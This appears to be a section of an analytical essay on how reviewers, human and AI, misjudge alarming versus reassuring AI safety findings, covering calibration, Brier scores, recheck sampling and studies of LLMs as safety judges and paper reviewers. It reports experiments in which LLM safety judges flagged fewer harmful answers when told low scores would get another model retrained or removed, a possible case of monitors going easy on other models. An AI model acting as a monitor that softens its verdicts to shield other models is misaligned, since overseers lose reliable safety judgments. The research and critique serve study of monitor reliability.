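Suppose that, after two years, a team has scored its doubts about 40 alarming findings and 40 reassuring ones. Fourteen of each (35%) turned out to be wrong. On average, the team had given the alarming findings a 60% chance of being wrong and the reassuring findings 20%, so it doubted the alarming findings too much and apparently doubted the reassuring ones too little. With only 40 findings of each kind, the true error rate could plausibly be from 20% to 50%. The evidence about the alarming findings is firmer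 because 60% is well outside that range, while 20% is at its edge.

A common way to summarize such records is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if the finding was wrong and 0 if it held up. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who said 60% every time would have scored 0.29 on the alarming findings, while one who said 35% would have scored 0.23. A reviewer could do better by giving high probabilities to the findings that were wrong and low ones to the rest. The score depends on both that skill and calibration, so the team should also compare average doubt with the share of findings that were wrong.

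These scores do not show whether the doubt came from wanting the models to be safe or from a reasonable prior belief that alarms are usually false. In either case, the team should doubt alarming findings less and reassuring findings more in future.

A bigger problem is that a team learns whether a finding was right only when somebody rechecks it. Suppose this team had rechecked all 40 alarming findings but only 10 of the reassuring ones. It would have found 14 errors in the first group and perhaps 3 or 4 in the second, and might have concluded that it was right to be suspicious of alarming findings. Errors in reassuring findings can also stay hidden until a model does harm. The team should therefore recheck a random sample of findings from both groups, equally thoroughly.

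### Language models as reviewers

Language models already do some reviewing. *Prestige over merit* describes a trial at the AI conference ICLR in 2025 in which feedback from a model led 27% of reviewers to update their reviews. Models also judged the final audits in Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment research. They are convenient subjects for seeded tests because a team can show a model both versions of a report without it remembering the first. However, models can confuse the causes of doubt much as people do.

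Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran the nearest thing to an experiment on AI safety reviewers. They asked three models to judge whether 1,520 answers were safe or unsafe. Some answers were plainly safe, some subtly harmful and some openly dangerous. Each judge saw every answer four times, once with no added information and once with each of three statements about the consequences of its scores. One statement was that low scores would lead to the retraining of the model that wrote the answer, another was that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, and the third was that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

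On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the judges mostly became more lenient. When one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was told that low scores would lead to retraining, the share of subtly harmful answers it flagged fell from 38.7% to 32.7%, and the share of safe answers it flagged fell from 10% to 7.3%. Its signal-detection threshold rose from 0.78 to 0.95 while its sensitivity stayed at about 1.0, so it flagged less but could tell harmful answers from safe ones about as well as before. DeepSeek-V3 changed differently when told that high scores would lead to release. It flagged fewer subtly harmful answers but slightly more safe ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart.

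The evidence for general leniency is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but include cases where nothing changed. In their detailed results for HarmBench, flagging fell 30 times and rose 3 times. For WildGuard, a collection of answers to real users' requests, it fell 16 times and rose 13 times.

The results also don't show that the judges wanted to protect other models. The instructions without consequences said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The others added that it was taking part in safety monitoring, a safety audit or a decision about release, which may have changed what it expected to see. Gupta and colleagues did not test an added statement of similar length that mentioned no consequences. Concern about the damage from a wrong judgment does not explain the results well either. A harmful model does more damage if millions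 of people use it, so a judge weighing that damage should have become stricter when high scores meant release. Instead, all three judges flagged fewer subtly harmful HarmBench answers.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning, and a search of that reasoning for certain words and phrases found no mention of the consequences. Reading a model's stated reasons may therefore be no substitute for changing the circumstances and comparing its verdicts.

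*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to the same motives as people by giving ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion. Those studies had tried to make people care more about accuracy or about their party, for example by telling them they would have to justify their opinions or their party loyalty. The models' average answers did not closely track people's in any of the four studies. Several models often declined to answer, and only three answered often enough for comparison in all four.

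The models also rated arguments less consistently than people did. People tended to support a policy more when they found the arguments for it stronger, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that measured this. The correlations for o3-mini, the most consistent model across both studies, were only 0.67 and 0.66.

These results do not show that models are impartial. Pate and colleagues mostly tested small or older models, and gave them no political identity in the main experiment. They cite other work in which models given a persona imitated motivated reasoning, although adding demographic details in one of their own studies did not produce the human pattern. A team that tells a model to act as a sceptical reviewer or a company representative could therefore introduce a bias the model would not otherwise show. The original studies also relied partly on party endorsements,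 so even a close match between models and people would not have proved a motive.

Models that review research show more ordinary biases. In the *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulation, they overrated papers written by language models and undervalued human papers containing critical discussion. The study traces these biases to features of the writing and to how the papers framed criticism, though the preference for papers by language models might look like self-interest. The bias against critical discussion could still matter a great deal for safety reports, since an alarming report usually has to discuss at length what went wrong.

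Models can also differ in how readily they criticize. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR. The models used a narrower range of ratings than people did, and how their judgments compared with people's depended on the model. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compared models' stated confidence with how far their scores were from the human median, and found that the models tended to score papers too high.

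A team that changes its reviewing model may change its threshold for doubting a report without noticing. It could test every new model on the same seeded reports before relying on it, and again whenever it rewrites the instructions. If the model flagged alarming reports more readily than reassuring ones, the team could correct the threshold without deciding whether the model had learned an expectation or something more like a preference.
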